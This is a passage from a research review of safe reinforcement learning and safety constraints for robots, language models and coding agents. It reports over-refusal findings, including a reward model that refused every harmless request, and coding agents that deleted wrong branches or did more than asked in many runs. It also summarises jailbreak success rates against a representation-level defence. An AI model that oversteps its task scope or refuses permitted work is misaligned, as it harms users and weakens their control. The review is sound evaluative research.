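With no dead zone, the policy was about as unsafe as the standard model's, so the dead zone seems to account for the improvement. A δ of 1 gave the best balance, but Li and colleagues could see this only because the simulator reports the true cost. A designer without that information might compare how accurately each version classifies runs. On Goal, the accuracies were 84%, 85%, 87% and 88%, which would slightly favour a δ of 2 and would not show that the true cost falls by about nine units as δ rises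 from 0.1 to 1.

Adjusting δ during policy training is supposed to compensate for a bad starting value. If the adjustment was active in these tests, it did not compensate enough. The second stage as a whole did help, because without it the true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both over the limit.

A simpler remedy would be to keep the standard model and set a stricter limit. Li and colleagues tried this on Goal and report that it lowered the true cost but gave a worse trade-off between cost and reward. They also object that the limit is unknown in practice, so nobody knows how far to lower it. This objection is fair, but it also applies to choosing δ.

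### An evaluator who is never wrong

As in Yifru and Baheri's experiments, a program judged the robots' runs. It computed each run's true cost, chose the run with the lower cost in every comparison, and labelled a run safe if its cost was within the limit. At a minute each, 20,000 comparisons would take a person about 333 hours.

The program also labels runs differently from how a person would. On Goal, it labels a run safe at 20 units of collision cost and unsafe at 21. A person would find it hard to count these units and would probably call both runs unsafe. The learned constraint would then be much stricter than the one in the experiment, and the robot might hardly move.

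Another difficulty is that Li and colleagues sampled the runs for their 18,000 recorded comparisons from an agent trained with the same Lagrangian method they use elsewhere with the true costs. A designer who doesn't know the constraint wouldn't have such an agent, and other recordings might contain fewer runs near the limit, where labels are most informative.

The perfect evaluator may have caused part of the problem that the dead zone solves. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a cost difference from how often people choose each side. If evaluators prefer one run to another 73% of the time, the model infers a difference of 1, and if they prefer it 95% of the time, a difference of 3. An evaluator who always chooses the lower cost gives the same answer whether the difference is 1 or 100, so the answers show only which run has the lower cost. People who hesitate over close cases would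 provide some information about size, and the standard model might then underestimate the costs of the worst runs by less. Li and colleagues' robot experiments can't show whether this happens, because none of them used an evaluator who hesitates.

### When judges disagree

Li and colleagues list the assumption of noise-free feedback as a limitation of their method, and they tested the method with some preference labels deliberately made wrong. They measured how far the distribution of learned costs was from the true distribution, so lower numbers are better.

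| Wrong labels | Goal: PbCRL | Goal: standard model | Blocked road: PbCRL | Blocked road: standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, PbCRL no longer had an advantage when 30% of labels were wrong. Even at 10%, its distance from the true distribution was 36.8, close to the 38.9 it had with clean labels and no dead zone. The policy trained without the dead zone had a true cost of 28.05, which was over the limit, so 10% noise may be enough to make PbCRL exceed it again. This is only a guess, because the noise test didn't measure the policies' true costs. On the blocked road, a simulated driving task, the two methods were about equally close to the true distribution at every noise level.

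People disagree about safety often enough for this to matter. In Dai and colleagues' study, crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety 66.53% of the time. If there are two possible answers and each person independently picks the correct one with the same probability, then each is wrong about 21% of the time. This error rate is between the 10% at which PbCRL still had an advantage on Goal and the 30% at which it had none.

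The estimate is rough, because people judging text may disagree more or less than people judging robots. Separating the two questions raised agreement a little, from 61.65% when crowdworkers gave one overall preference. Researchers inspected a tenth of the separate judgements and approved at least 90% of those, but approving someone else's answer is easier than reaching the same answer independently.

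People can also disagree without either being mistaken. A nervous passenger and an impatient one may both describe the same drive accurately and still disagree about whether it was safe. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not this kind of disagreement, and a single cost function fitted to both passengers describes neither. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, address an easier case, in which users want different things but share the same safety criteria. They extract the shared criteria from the users' preferences and apply them to new tasks, much as Shah and colleagues look for prohibitions that experts with different goals all obey.

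Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) report in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that their method, PreSa, learned safe robot policies with high rewards from both synthetic and human feedback.

### The language model test

Li and colleagues also tried PbCRL on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, using the human judgements that Dai and colleagues had collected. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare each method's responses with those from before this training. Gemini rated PbCRL's responses more harmless in 82.1% of comparisons and more helpful in 80.7%. For Safe RLHF, the figures were 76.5% and 79.4%. Li and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and do not report how much the results vary between training runs.

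The test also provides little evidence about whether the dead zone achieves its main purpose, which is to stop a policy from exceeding the limit unnoticed. The average learned cost was −3.03 with PbCRL and −2.97 with Safe RLHF, both far below zero. A version trained only to be helpful, with no cost model, had an average of −0.57. If the limit was zero, that version would have met it too, so the constraint was hardly needed. PbCRL's higher score for harmlessness may be real, but it probably came from clearer differences between responses rather than from a better estimate of the average.

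### Rare disasters

Even with perfect costs, some runs can be very bad while the average stays within its limit, as happened with the simulated car in *Saute RL*. Li and colleagues' argument for a long tail is another reason to distrust averages, because the average is a poorer guide to the worst runs when the tail is longer.

The dead zone does little about a very rare disaster. If one run in 10,000 ends in disaster and every other run has a learned cost of −0.5, the disaster would need a learned cost of about 5,000 to bring the average up to zero, but a cost of 10 already fits an unsafe label almost perfectly. A dead zone of 1 adds only about 0.0001 to the average. The evaluator would also have at most about four disasters to learn from, since 20,000 comparisons involve at most 40,000 different runs.

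*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the trained language model is likely to meet the limit, and proposes a method that does. But its limit still applies to the learned cost, so a cost model that underestimates harm would undermine the guarantee.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison to a reference policy. For every level of cost, the new policy must be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed that level. A policy can't meet this condition by offsetting disasters with very safe responses. Because the condition depends only on the order of the costs, the comparison would still be correct if the cost model ranked every response correctly but got the sizes of the costs wrong. The designer must supply a reference policy whose risk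 of disaster is acceptable, which may be difficult for a new system.

Collecting the judgements can also cause harm, because the policies have to be run before the evaluator can judge them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy run during training to satisfy the harmlessness limits, including variants run only to collect feedback. For a robot, this requirement would prevent many accidents, but it would also give the evaluator fewer bad runs to compare, and so less evidence about how bad the worst ones are.

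## Rules in ordinary language: written constraints for agents and language models

People can often pick the safer of two runs without being able to say what made it safer. When they can explain it, they usually use a sentence such as "stay off the grass", and giving the agent just that sentence would be convenient. This requires a way to turn the sentence into costs. Early researchers trained a small neural network to do this, and developers of language models now mostly use another language model.

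### A new sentence for every episode

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* introduced HazardWorld, a set of simulated tasks in which every episode comes with a constraint written in free text. In the simpler version, an agent moves around a 13 × 13 grid, sees the 7 × 7 squares around it and collects a ball, a box and a key. Some squares contain lava, water or grass. Crowdworkers wrote 984 constraints of three kinds. A budgetary constraint limits how often the agent may step on something, a relational constraint limits how close the agent may come to something, and a sequential constraint takes effect after some event. For example, a sequential constraint might forbid the agent to walk on water after it has walked on grass.

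A module called the constraint interpreter takes as input the sentence and a view of the agent's surroundings. It outputs a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks the squares the constraint is about, and a budget, the number of times the agent may enter them. If the sentence allows five steps on lava, the mask should mark every visible lava square and the budget should be 5. In CMDP terms, the mask supplies the cost function and the budget supplies the threshold. The policy receives both, together with the number of violations so far minus the budget. After three steps on lava this number is −2, so the agent may take two more. For sequential constraints, the interpreter also keeps a record of where the agent has been.

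The researchers first trained the interpreter on data from an agent that moved at random, using the true masks and budgets as labels. They then trained the policy on the interpreter's predictions. The test used new maps, 197 sentences that the agent had never seen and a different reward, in which the key was worth −3 instead of 3. The agent received no penalties during the test, so the sentence was its only information about the constraint.

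It earned up to 11 times as much reward as the baselines, with up to 1.8 times fewer violations. The main baseline was a single network that took in the sentence and the surroundings together. In most cases it failed to learn the new task, so the factor of 11 partly reflects how little a baseline earned. More usefully, the separate interpreter could handle two constraints at once. The researchers added the masks together, without retraining.

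The researchers said the benchmark was far from solved. The agent had most trouble with robots that have many sensor readings, with complicated sentences, and with tasks that need planning or memory. The sentences were also easier than real ones, because each crowdworker knew the forbidden thing and the exact number or distance before writing. Every sentence therefore had one correct meaning, which was also recorded in the simulator. The researchers hoped that a cleaning robot might one day obey "don't get too close to the TV", but that sentence doesn't contain a distance. A modern language model would read all 984 constraints easily, but it still couldn't determine the intended distance from that sentence.

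### Splitting a rule into small questions

The rule "do not help with serious harm" is uncontroversial, but it doesn't settle whether a language model may summarise a famous poisoning case. Constitutional AI, an early method for training models on written principles, used guidelines about as broad as this one, and a model judged which of two responses was less harmful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) object that this leaves the judging model too much discretion. Their method, developed at OpenAI, narrows the rule in stages.

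A content policy first sorts requests into categories. Under "criminal advice", for example, a request for instructions belongs to one category and a request to summarise a historical crime to another. A behaviour policy then assigns a type of response to each category. The model should briefly refuse to give the instructions, but it should write the summary. If someone talks about self-harm, the model should acknowledge their distress and decline to describe methods.

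Researchers then break each type of response into propositions, statements about a response that are either true or false. Examples are "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "provides at least some of what the user asked for". If the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks first, a preachy refusal ranks lower, and a response that provides what the user asked for ranks last. If the request is harmless, a helpful response ranks first.

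During training, a second language model called the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues found that models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they rate a response against a whole policy. The reward is then

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where each φ is mostly one of the grader's probabilities and each w is a weight. A program fits the weights to artificial examples, so that a better-ranked response scores at least 1 point more than a worse one.

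Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helpfulness reward is 2.0 for full instructions for a crime and 0.5 for a polite refusal. The grader's probability that a response "provides at least some of what the user asked for" is multiplied by a weight of −3 and added to that reward. If the probability is 0.95 for the instructions and 0.02 for the refusal, the totals are −0.85 and 0.44, and training favours the refusal. But if the model puts the same instructions into a short story and the probability drops to 0.3, the total with the same helpfulness reward is 1.1, and training favours the story. The model learns the policy as the grader applies it, however carefully people wrote it.

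Mu and colleagues therefore labelled 518 responses by hand and adjusted the grader's prompts until its answers matched their labels. This worked only with a capable grader. Average accuracy was 44% for the smallest of four models and 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4.

The study compared three versions of a language model. The first was trained only on ratings of helpfulness, the second also on human ratings of safety, and the third on rule-based rewards. The first column of the table comes from human evaluators. The second column comes from applying the grader's own propositions to responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real ChatGPT conversations.

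| Training | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe prompts with disallowed content in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| Human safety ratings | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 4.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the last version because it has the best combined score for safety and usefulness, but that score treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. On the unsafe prompts, models trained with rule-based rewards produced far more disallowed content than those trained with human ratings. The ratio was still about four when Llama Guard, an independent classifier, was used to classify the responses. This is a good trade for a rule against rudeness but may be a poor one when the rule is meant to prevent serious harm. The method also adds fixed weights to the reward, so nothing in training keeps the rate of harmful responses below a chosen limit. In Safe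 RLHF, the multiplier is meant to do this.

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, uses the written policy more directly. The model learns the text itself and reasons about it before answering. This could help with cases that nobody wrote a proposition for, but the model that answers must now interpret the policy too.

### What "diverse" turned out to mean

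Mu and colleagues also describe an instruction that went wrong. To collect the human safety ratings, they asked annotators to gather four diverse responses to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. The first model trained on these ratings had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set.

They traced the problem to the instructions, which did not specify how often the sets of four responses to harmless requests should include a needless refusal. Only a third of the sets included one. Refusals therefore appeared in the data as good responses about three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety ratings had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

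To repair the data, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the weaker responses to every harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The human-ratings model in the table was trained on the repaired data. The researchers also had to revise the instructions while the annotators were working, to explain what they meant by "diverse" and add concrete examples. An annotator who collected four different helpful answers could reasonably have thought them diverse.

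Other gaps were harder to foresee. Some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

Mu and colleagues argue that errors like these are easier to fix with rule-based rewards. A researcher rewrites the question for the grader, and the new wording applies to all the data at once, whereas old human ratings may have to be thrown away. This is an advantage, but somebody has to notice the error first. A model that refuses everything is easy to notice, but if the word had been misread in the other direction, the model might have become slightly too willing to help with crimes, and the mistake could have lasted much longer.

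### Three judges and one specification

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, each describing how the company's models should behave. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes these two as the only specifications that are official, up to date and public. Because they are public, anyone can test whether different readers understand them the same way.

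In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole Model Spec to three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had each judge whether 5,000 responses by OpenAI's models complied with it. Anthropic's model flagged 48% of the responses as problematic or unclear, and the other two flagged about 36% each.

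Pairs of the three judges agreed 72% of the time on average, but judges who flagged 40% of responses at random would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, expresses agreement above chance as a fraction of the maximum possible. Here that was about 20 of 48 percentage points, or 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 judged the response compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it noncompliant because leaving out two established theories made the course inaccurate. No judge was always stricter than the others, and Zhang and colleagues, who checked such cases, concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations and few from carelessness.

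Sometimes no response can comply with every principle. The Model Spec asks models to assume that users have good intentions, and it also restricts dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, refusing may break the first principle and answering may break the second. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts by looking for requests that OpenAI's models handled very differently. Where five of these models disagreed most, the judges found all five at fault 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers generated the requests to set values against each other.

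### One judge that disagrees with itself

Liao and colleagues found that a single model can also read the same rule in two ways. They simplified the Model Spec to 57 rules and had each of six models judge 500 conversations, once against all the rules together and once against each rule separately. If breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, the two procedures should give the same verdict.

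Models often reached a different verdict on a rule when they were given other rules alongside it. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant replied that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no major violation of any rule when given all 57. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules in the set, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. In almost all of the changes, the models became more lenient when the rule was given with others.

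The separate verdicts may be too strict, so they don't establish that a long document weakens its own rules. If a judge checks harmless responses against 57 rules and wrongly flags 2% of them on each rule, independently, it will flag 68% of them on at least one. Many of the largest changes also concerned rules of style, such as "be warm" and "be curious", and an answer about tax law doesn't need to be warm. Liao and colleagues don't claim to know which interpretation is correct, since there are no known correct verdicts for the Model Spec.

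The leniency is more worrying for rules that should have no exceptions. One rule forbids a model to pursue objectives other than those it was given, and all six models were less likely to find violations of it when they were given the other rules as well. Liao and colleagues also report more lenient verdicts on several rules in OpenAI's highest category, including the rule that an agent must act within an agreed scope. Training and auditing could therefore apply different standards. Methods such as rule-based rewards usually score one rule at a time, so they apply the stricter reading. If an auditor then shows a judge the whole document, the judge may not flag violations that the training was meant to prevent.

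Making the judge go through the rules one by one before its final verdict reduced the conflicts for three of the six models but increased them for two. Liao and colleagues had more success when they trained a judge to be consistent or rewrote the rules, which suggests that the conflicts came from both the judge and the wording of the rules.

### Longer definitions

Rewriting a rule usually means adding detail. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), the definition of harassment alone is more than 300 lines long. It lists the elements that must be present, the order in which to check them, and rulings on borderline cases, such as criticism of how a public figure does their job. Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems.

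Models from several companies label real conversations using the same definition, and their disagreements show which rulings are missing. Each disagreement points to a passage in the definition that the models interpret differently. An AI system drafts a correction, a person accepts or changes it, and the models label the same conversations again. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long definitions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57. Much of the improvement came from explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and insults aimed at the AI. A much smaller model could not follow the long text and disagreed about ten times as often.

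Agreement doesn't show that a definition is right, since a definition under which nothing counts as harassment would produce perfect agreement. Berlin and Swanda partly address this by comparing the models' labels with those of human experts, but the strongest evidence for their method is about consistency. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a related danger in law, where some judges have begun to ask language models for the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. The model's answer gives one reading and hides the rival readings that the dispute is about. With a 300-line definition, a person has at least chosen the reading and written it down.

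The detail that makes a rule clear to a language model can also make it too long for a person to apply. Berlin and Swanda gave the long definitions to people as well as models. For non-violent crime, three human annotators disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, while three language models disagreed on 84. The annotators tended to put a conversation in a neighbouring category or react to alarming words without going through the steps.

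### Boundaries inside the model

Developers can also skip the wording and learn a constraint from examples of safe and unsafe text. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, do this with the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama2-7B. Their method, Safety Polytope, assumes that safe text occupies a region of this space with flat sides. It describes each side by a linear limit:

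φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k

Here f is a list of features computed from the model's internal numbers, φₖ is a list of weights and ξₖ is a limit. Text counts as safe only if it satisfies every limit. Suppose there are two features, and the limits are 0.6 on the first, 0.5 on the second and 0.9 on their sum. A text with features 0.5 and 0.45 satisfies the first two limits but breaks the third, because the sum is 0.95.

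The program learns the weights and limits from texts labelled safe or unsafe. It tries to place safe texts inside every boundary and each unsafe text outside one boundary that it picks for that text. A small extra network, the concept encoder, first converts the internal numbers into features that are mostly zero, which helps different boundaries respond to different kinds of harm. When the model writes a response, the program checks the features before each new word. If they are outside the region, it changes the internal numbers as little as it can to bring the features back inside. In the example, lowering either feature by 0.05 would be enough. The language model's parameters stay the same.

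The idea comes from Lindner and colleagues' guarantee about mixtures of safe policies. Their method of computing the region is infeasible in a space with thousands of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues trained a classifier instead, which does not carry the guarantee. The classifier's accuracy was about 91% for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B, and 84% for Qwen2-1.5B.

Chen and colleagues tested the method against nine kinds of attack (prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text). For each language model, they trained the boundaries on examples of the three most effective kinds.

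| Model | Successful attacks without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The result for Ministral-8B calls for some caution, because Chen and colleagues observed that the method often made this model produce incoherent text under attack. An attack that produces gibberish has failed, so it is counted in the table as a success for the defence. MMLU wouldn't reveal the problem either, because its questions are harmless and the program changes the internal numbers only when they are outside the region. Similarly, the sepsis policy passed its safety test because it avoided high doses by hardly giving the drug.

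An ordinary neural network classified the texts for Llama2-7B more accurately, at 97%, but it was a weaker defence when Chen and colleagues used it to steer the model. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of a learned constraint, as it was for the robots with learned costs.

Chen and colleagues tested what the boundaries had learned by masking words in example sentences and measuring which boundaries responded. One responded most to words about kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying, although the program had never received labels for these categories. This is encouraging, but it covers only a few boundaries and the words the researchers tried. Many other boundaries were rarely active in training, so what they would forbid is unknown.

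### Learning a rule as text

Ideally, a program would look at examples and write down the rule they share in a form people could read. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes something close to this, a framework that infers both the reward and the constraints from text demonstrations of good and bad behaviour.

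The researchers have tested very little of this approach so far. The experiment used a grid of 5 × 5 rooms with one danger zone and later two. The agent read its position as a sentence, such as "You are in room (1, 2)", but the constraint it learned was a table with the estimated probability of a violation for each action in each room. The program never produced a rule in words. The researchers also supplied the reward instead of inferring it.

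In the basic version, the learned table reduced violations from 1.76 to 0.83 per episode before the second danger zone appeared, and from 2.59 to 1.52 afterwards. But the agent safely reached the goal in only about a fifth of episodes. The table also gave some harmless moves a raised probability of violation, probably because the training labelled every step of a bad demonstration as a violation, including the harmless ones on the way to the danger.

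Chua and colleagues then used DistilBERT, a small language model, as the agent and report that it committed no violations. Its success rate was 0.2, compared with 0.9 for a version with a hand-written constraint, which committed 0.08 violations per episode. The spread over ten trials matches what would happen if two trials always succeeded and eight never did. An agent can also avoid violations by staying in safe rooms and never reaching the goal, so the lack of violations is weak evidence that DistilBERT learned the rule.

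### Correcting a mistake

Written rules and learned boundaries differ most when someone thinks the system made a mistake. Suppose a language model refuses to summarise a famous poisoning case, and a historian complains. Under a written policy, the developer can look up the category for historical summaries, see that the model should have complied, and check whether the grader misread the response. The historian can join the argument because the policy is in English. With Safety Polytope, the developer may find that the text was 0.3 over the limit on boundary 22. The developer can label the summary "safe", add it to the training data and retrain, but it is hard to predict what else the boundary will then allow.

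Labelled examples, in return, can capture a harm that nobody has put into words. Annotators who recognise a new kind of manipulation but can't define it can still label examples of it, whereas nobody could write a rule against it until they found the right description.

Written rules and learned boundaries are more alike than they first appear. A grader's sense of what counts as "judgmental" is also learned from data by a neural network, and it is about as hard to inspect as a learned boundary. Learned boundaries also depend on someone's wording, because annotators need instructions and a benchmark needs a definition of harm. Chen and colleagues took most of their attacks from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Berlin and Swanda point out that HarmBench names its categories of harm but doesn't publish criteria for where each one ends, so readers have to guess the boundaries from the examples.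 A program that learns from such data also has to infer the boundaries, and its mistakes can't be corrected by revising a written rule.

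## Software agents told too little: asking what may be changed

Developers can write general rules for a language model before they release it, but some limits depend on the task. If someone asks a software agent to clean up a folder, only that person may know which old files still matter. Such an instruction is underspecified because it leaves open which actions, objects or changes the user permits. The missing constraint becomes relevant only when the user gives the task, after training has finished, and often only the user can supply it.

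Much of what users leave out concerns side effects. Someone who asks a household robot to clean the floors may not think to tell it to shut the doors so the cat can't get out. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, work out which questions such a robot should ask before it starts.

### Free, locked and unknown

A robot's surroundings can be described as a list of features, such as the position of each box and whether each door is open. The robot may change free features, such as its own location, but must never change locked ones. The rest are unknown, because the user hasn't said anything about them. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user gives permission to change it.

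In CMDP terms, the cost is 1 in any state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value, and the threshold is zero. Each time the user permits a change to a feature, that feature is removed from the cost function.

Suppose a robot has to turn off a switch at the far end of a building, and the user hasn't mentioned the carpet, the box or the door along the way. With invented times, its options are:

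| Route | What it changes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet, pushing the box aside | Carpet and box | 4 minutes |
| Over the carpet, going round the box | Carpet | 5 minutes |
| Through the closed door | Door | 7 minutes |
| The long way round | Nothing | 10 minutes |

A robot that asks nothing has to take the long way round.

Before choosing a question, the robot works out which features could matter. It first plans as if every unknown feature were free to change. This gives the 4-minute route, so the carpet and the box matter. It then plans again with some of those features locked. With the carpet locked, the best route goes through the door, so the door matters too. The robot has no reason to ask about any other door that no best route uses. In the worst case, the number of plans doubles with each relevant feature, although Zhang and colleagues' procedure skips plans whose result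 follows from earlier ones.

### Choosing the question

Asking about every relevant feature could be tedious for the user, so Zhang and colleagues allow the robot one interruption, in which it may ask about at most k features. They choose the question by its regret, which is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of another question of the same size:

regret(q) = the largest value of u(q′, c) − u(q, c), over all q′ and c

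Here q is the set of features the robot asks about, q′ is any alternative set, and c is the set of features the user would allow it to change. The value u(q, c) is what the robot achieves after hearing the answer, when the only unknown features it may change are those in both q and c. The minimax-regret question is the one with the smallest regret.

With k = 2, the robot with the switch has three possible questions:

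| Ask about | Worst case | Time after asking | Time after the best other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and box | User would allow only the door | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Carpet and door | User would allow the carpet and box, but not the door | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Box and door | User would allow the carpet and box, but not the door | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. Permission to open the door saves three minutes if the user refuses to let the carpet be changed, while permission to move the box saves only one. A greedy method that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison would ask about the carpet and the box, because the fastest route changes both.

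A simpler rule, choosing the question with the best worst-case outcome, is useless here because every question has the same worst outcome, in which the user refuses everything and the robot takes ten minutes. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, had already compared the two rules in a related problem, where a program asks about an unknown reward. Policies chosen by minimax regret came much closer to the best possible result than those chosen for their worst-case outcome.

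Regret ignores how likely each answer is. If users nearly always allowed the robot to change the carpet and the box, asking about those two would save more time on average. Zhang and colleagues checked how much this matters by simulating users who allow each change with a fixed probability. Their method did better than the greedy one except when that probability was close to 0 or 1.

The main test used 1,500 random layouts of ten carpets on a 6 × 6 grid. The method found the same questions as an exhaustive search in less time. Its advantage over the greedy method was largest when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only some of them, for example four out of ten.

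In these tests, the robot had an exact model of the grid and a complete list of features. If the list had left out the cat, the robot would never have asked about it, and the cat would have been as unprotected as the unlisted vase in Safety Gym.

### When no permitted route is known

The 2018 method also assumes that the robot already has a safe route and is looking for a better one. Without the long way round, the only policy known to be safe might be to stand still, which changes nothing, but also leaves the switch on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) therefore requires the robot to reach its goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted route or shows that none exists.

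Suppose every route requires the robot to cross a carpet and then either move a box or open a door. The user will allow the carpet with probability 0.5, and the box and the door with probability 0.6 each. If the robot starts by asking about the box, because permission is more likely, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the carpet, it needs 1.7, because a single refusal shows that no route is possible. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, Zhang and colleagues' approximate methods asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. That strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question on the largest problems. The approximate methods still need an estimate of how likely the user is to permit each change, which a robot may have little basis for making in a new building.

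### Penalising every change

A designer can remove the need for questions by penalising every side effect in the agent's reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) distinguishes between methods like this, which minimise departures from a baseline, and those like Zhang and colleagues' method, which constrain the agent's actions.

But a general penalty doesn't depend on which changes the user would object to. If each changed feature counts as two extra minutes, the four routes score 8, 7, 9 and 10, and the robot crosses the carpet even if the user would have objected. At six minutes per change, they score 16, 11, 13 and 10, and the robot takes the long way round even if the user doesn't care about the carpet. The designer could set a separate penalty for each feature, but that requires the knowledge that was missing. A penalty on all changes can also discourage the task itself. A robot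 told to clean a floor has to change the floor, so somebody must exempt the intended changes from the penalty.

### Coding agents with vague instructions

Zhang and colleagues' robot treats whatever the user didn't mention as forbidden, but recent tests suggest that software agents built on language models often treat it as allowed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five such agents on DevOps work, which means releasing software and keeping it running. The 69 tasks included deleting an old branch of a code repository, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

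The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or production system. The simulated environment and the correct action stayed the same. The agents ran commands without asking for confirmation each time, but they could still stop and ask the user a question.

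An agent commits an action-boundary violation if it acts on the wrong object or does more than the task requires. For example, an agent asked to delete one old branch might delete a colleague's branch instead, or delete the right branch with a more destructive command than necessary. A program checked for both kinds of violation by comparing the system before and after each run and examining the agent's commands. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more.

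Each agent in the table combines a language model with a harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The last column is the number of runs with a violation divided by the number in which the agent acted.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Violation | Asked the user | Violation, when the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 58% |
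| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 68% |

Agents committed violations in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The range in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8% of "runs", covers only runs in which the agent acted. Four of the five agents committed violations at almost the same rate when they acted, so their overall rates differ mainly because some acted more often than others. DeepSeek acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked a question.

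How the instruction described the target mattered most. When it identified the target uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions, 8.6% of such runs were safe successes, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. Ji and colleagues found that agents tended to pick a plausible object from the context instead of checking which one the user meant.

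Agents acted almost as often when the damage from a mistake would have reached a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas a warning about the consequences doesn't show the agent what information is missing. Their data fit this explanation, since agents asked more often as the target became vaguer but not as the stakes rose.

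These rates don't predict how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, and real operators often have confirmation steps that the test switched off. The researchers also credited only one correct action per task, so they may have counted some defensible choices as violations.

### Finishing the task without knowing the rules

In *AM-Bench* (October 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues tested what happens when an instruction leaves out the constraint. They adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, transcribing audio and setting permissions on a folder. Each task had one version with full information and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Every combination of five models and four harnesses attempted each version three times, for 20,160 runs.

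Huang and colleagues scored completion and compliance separately. A run counts as complete if the agent produced the required result through the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent kept to the restrictions in the full version of the task, including any that its own instructions left out. A run is successful if it is both. The last column of the table gives an estimate of what the success rate would have been if somebody had answered the agents' questions.

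| Information given | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Asked the user | Successful, if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
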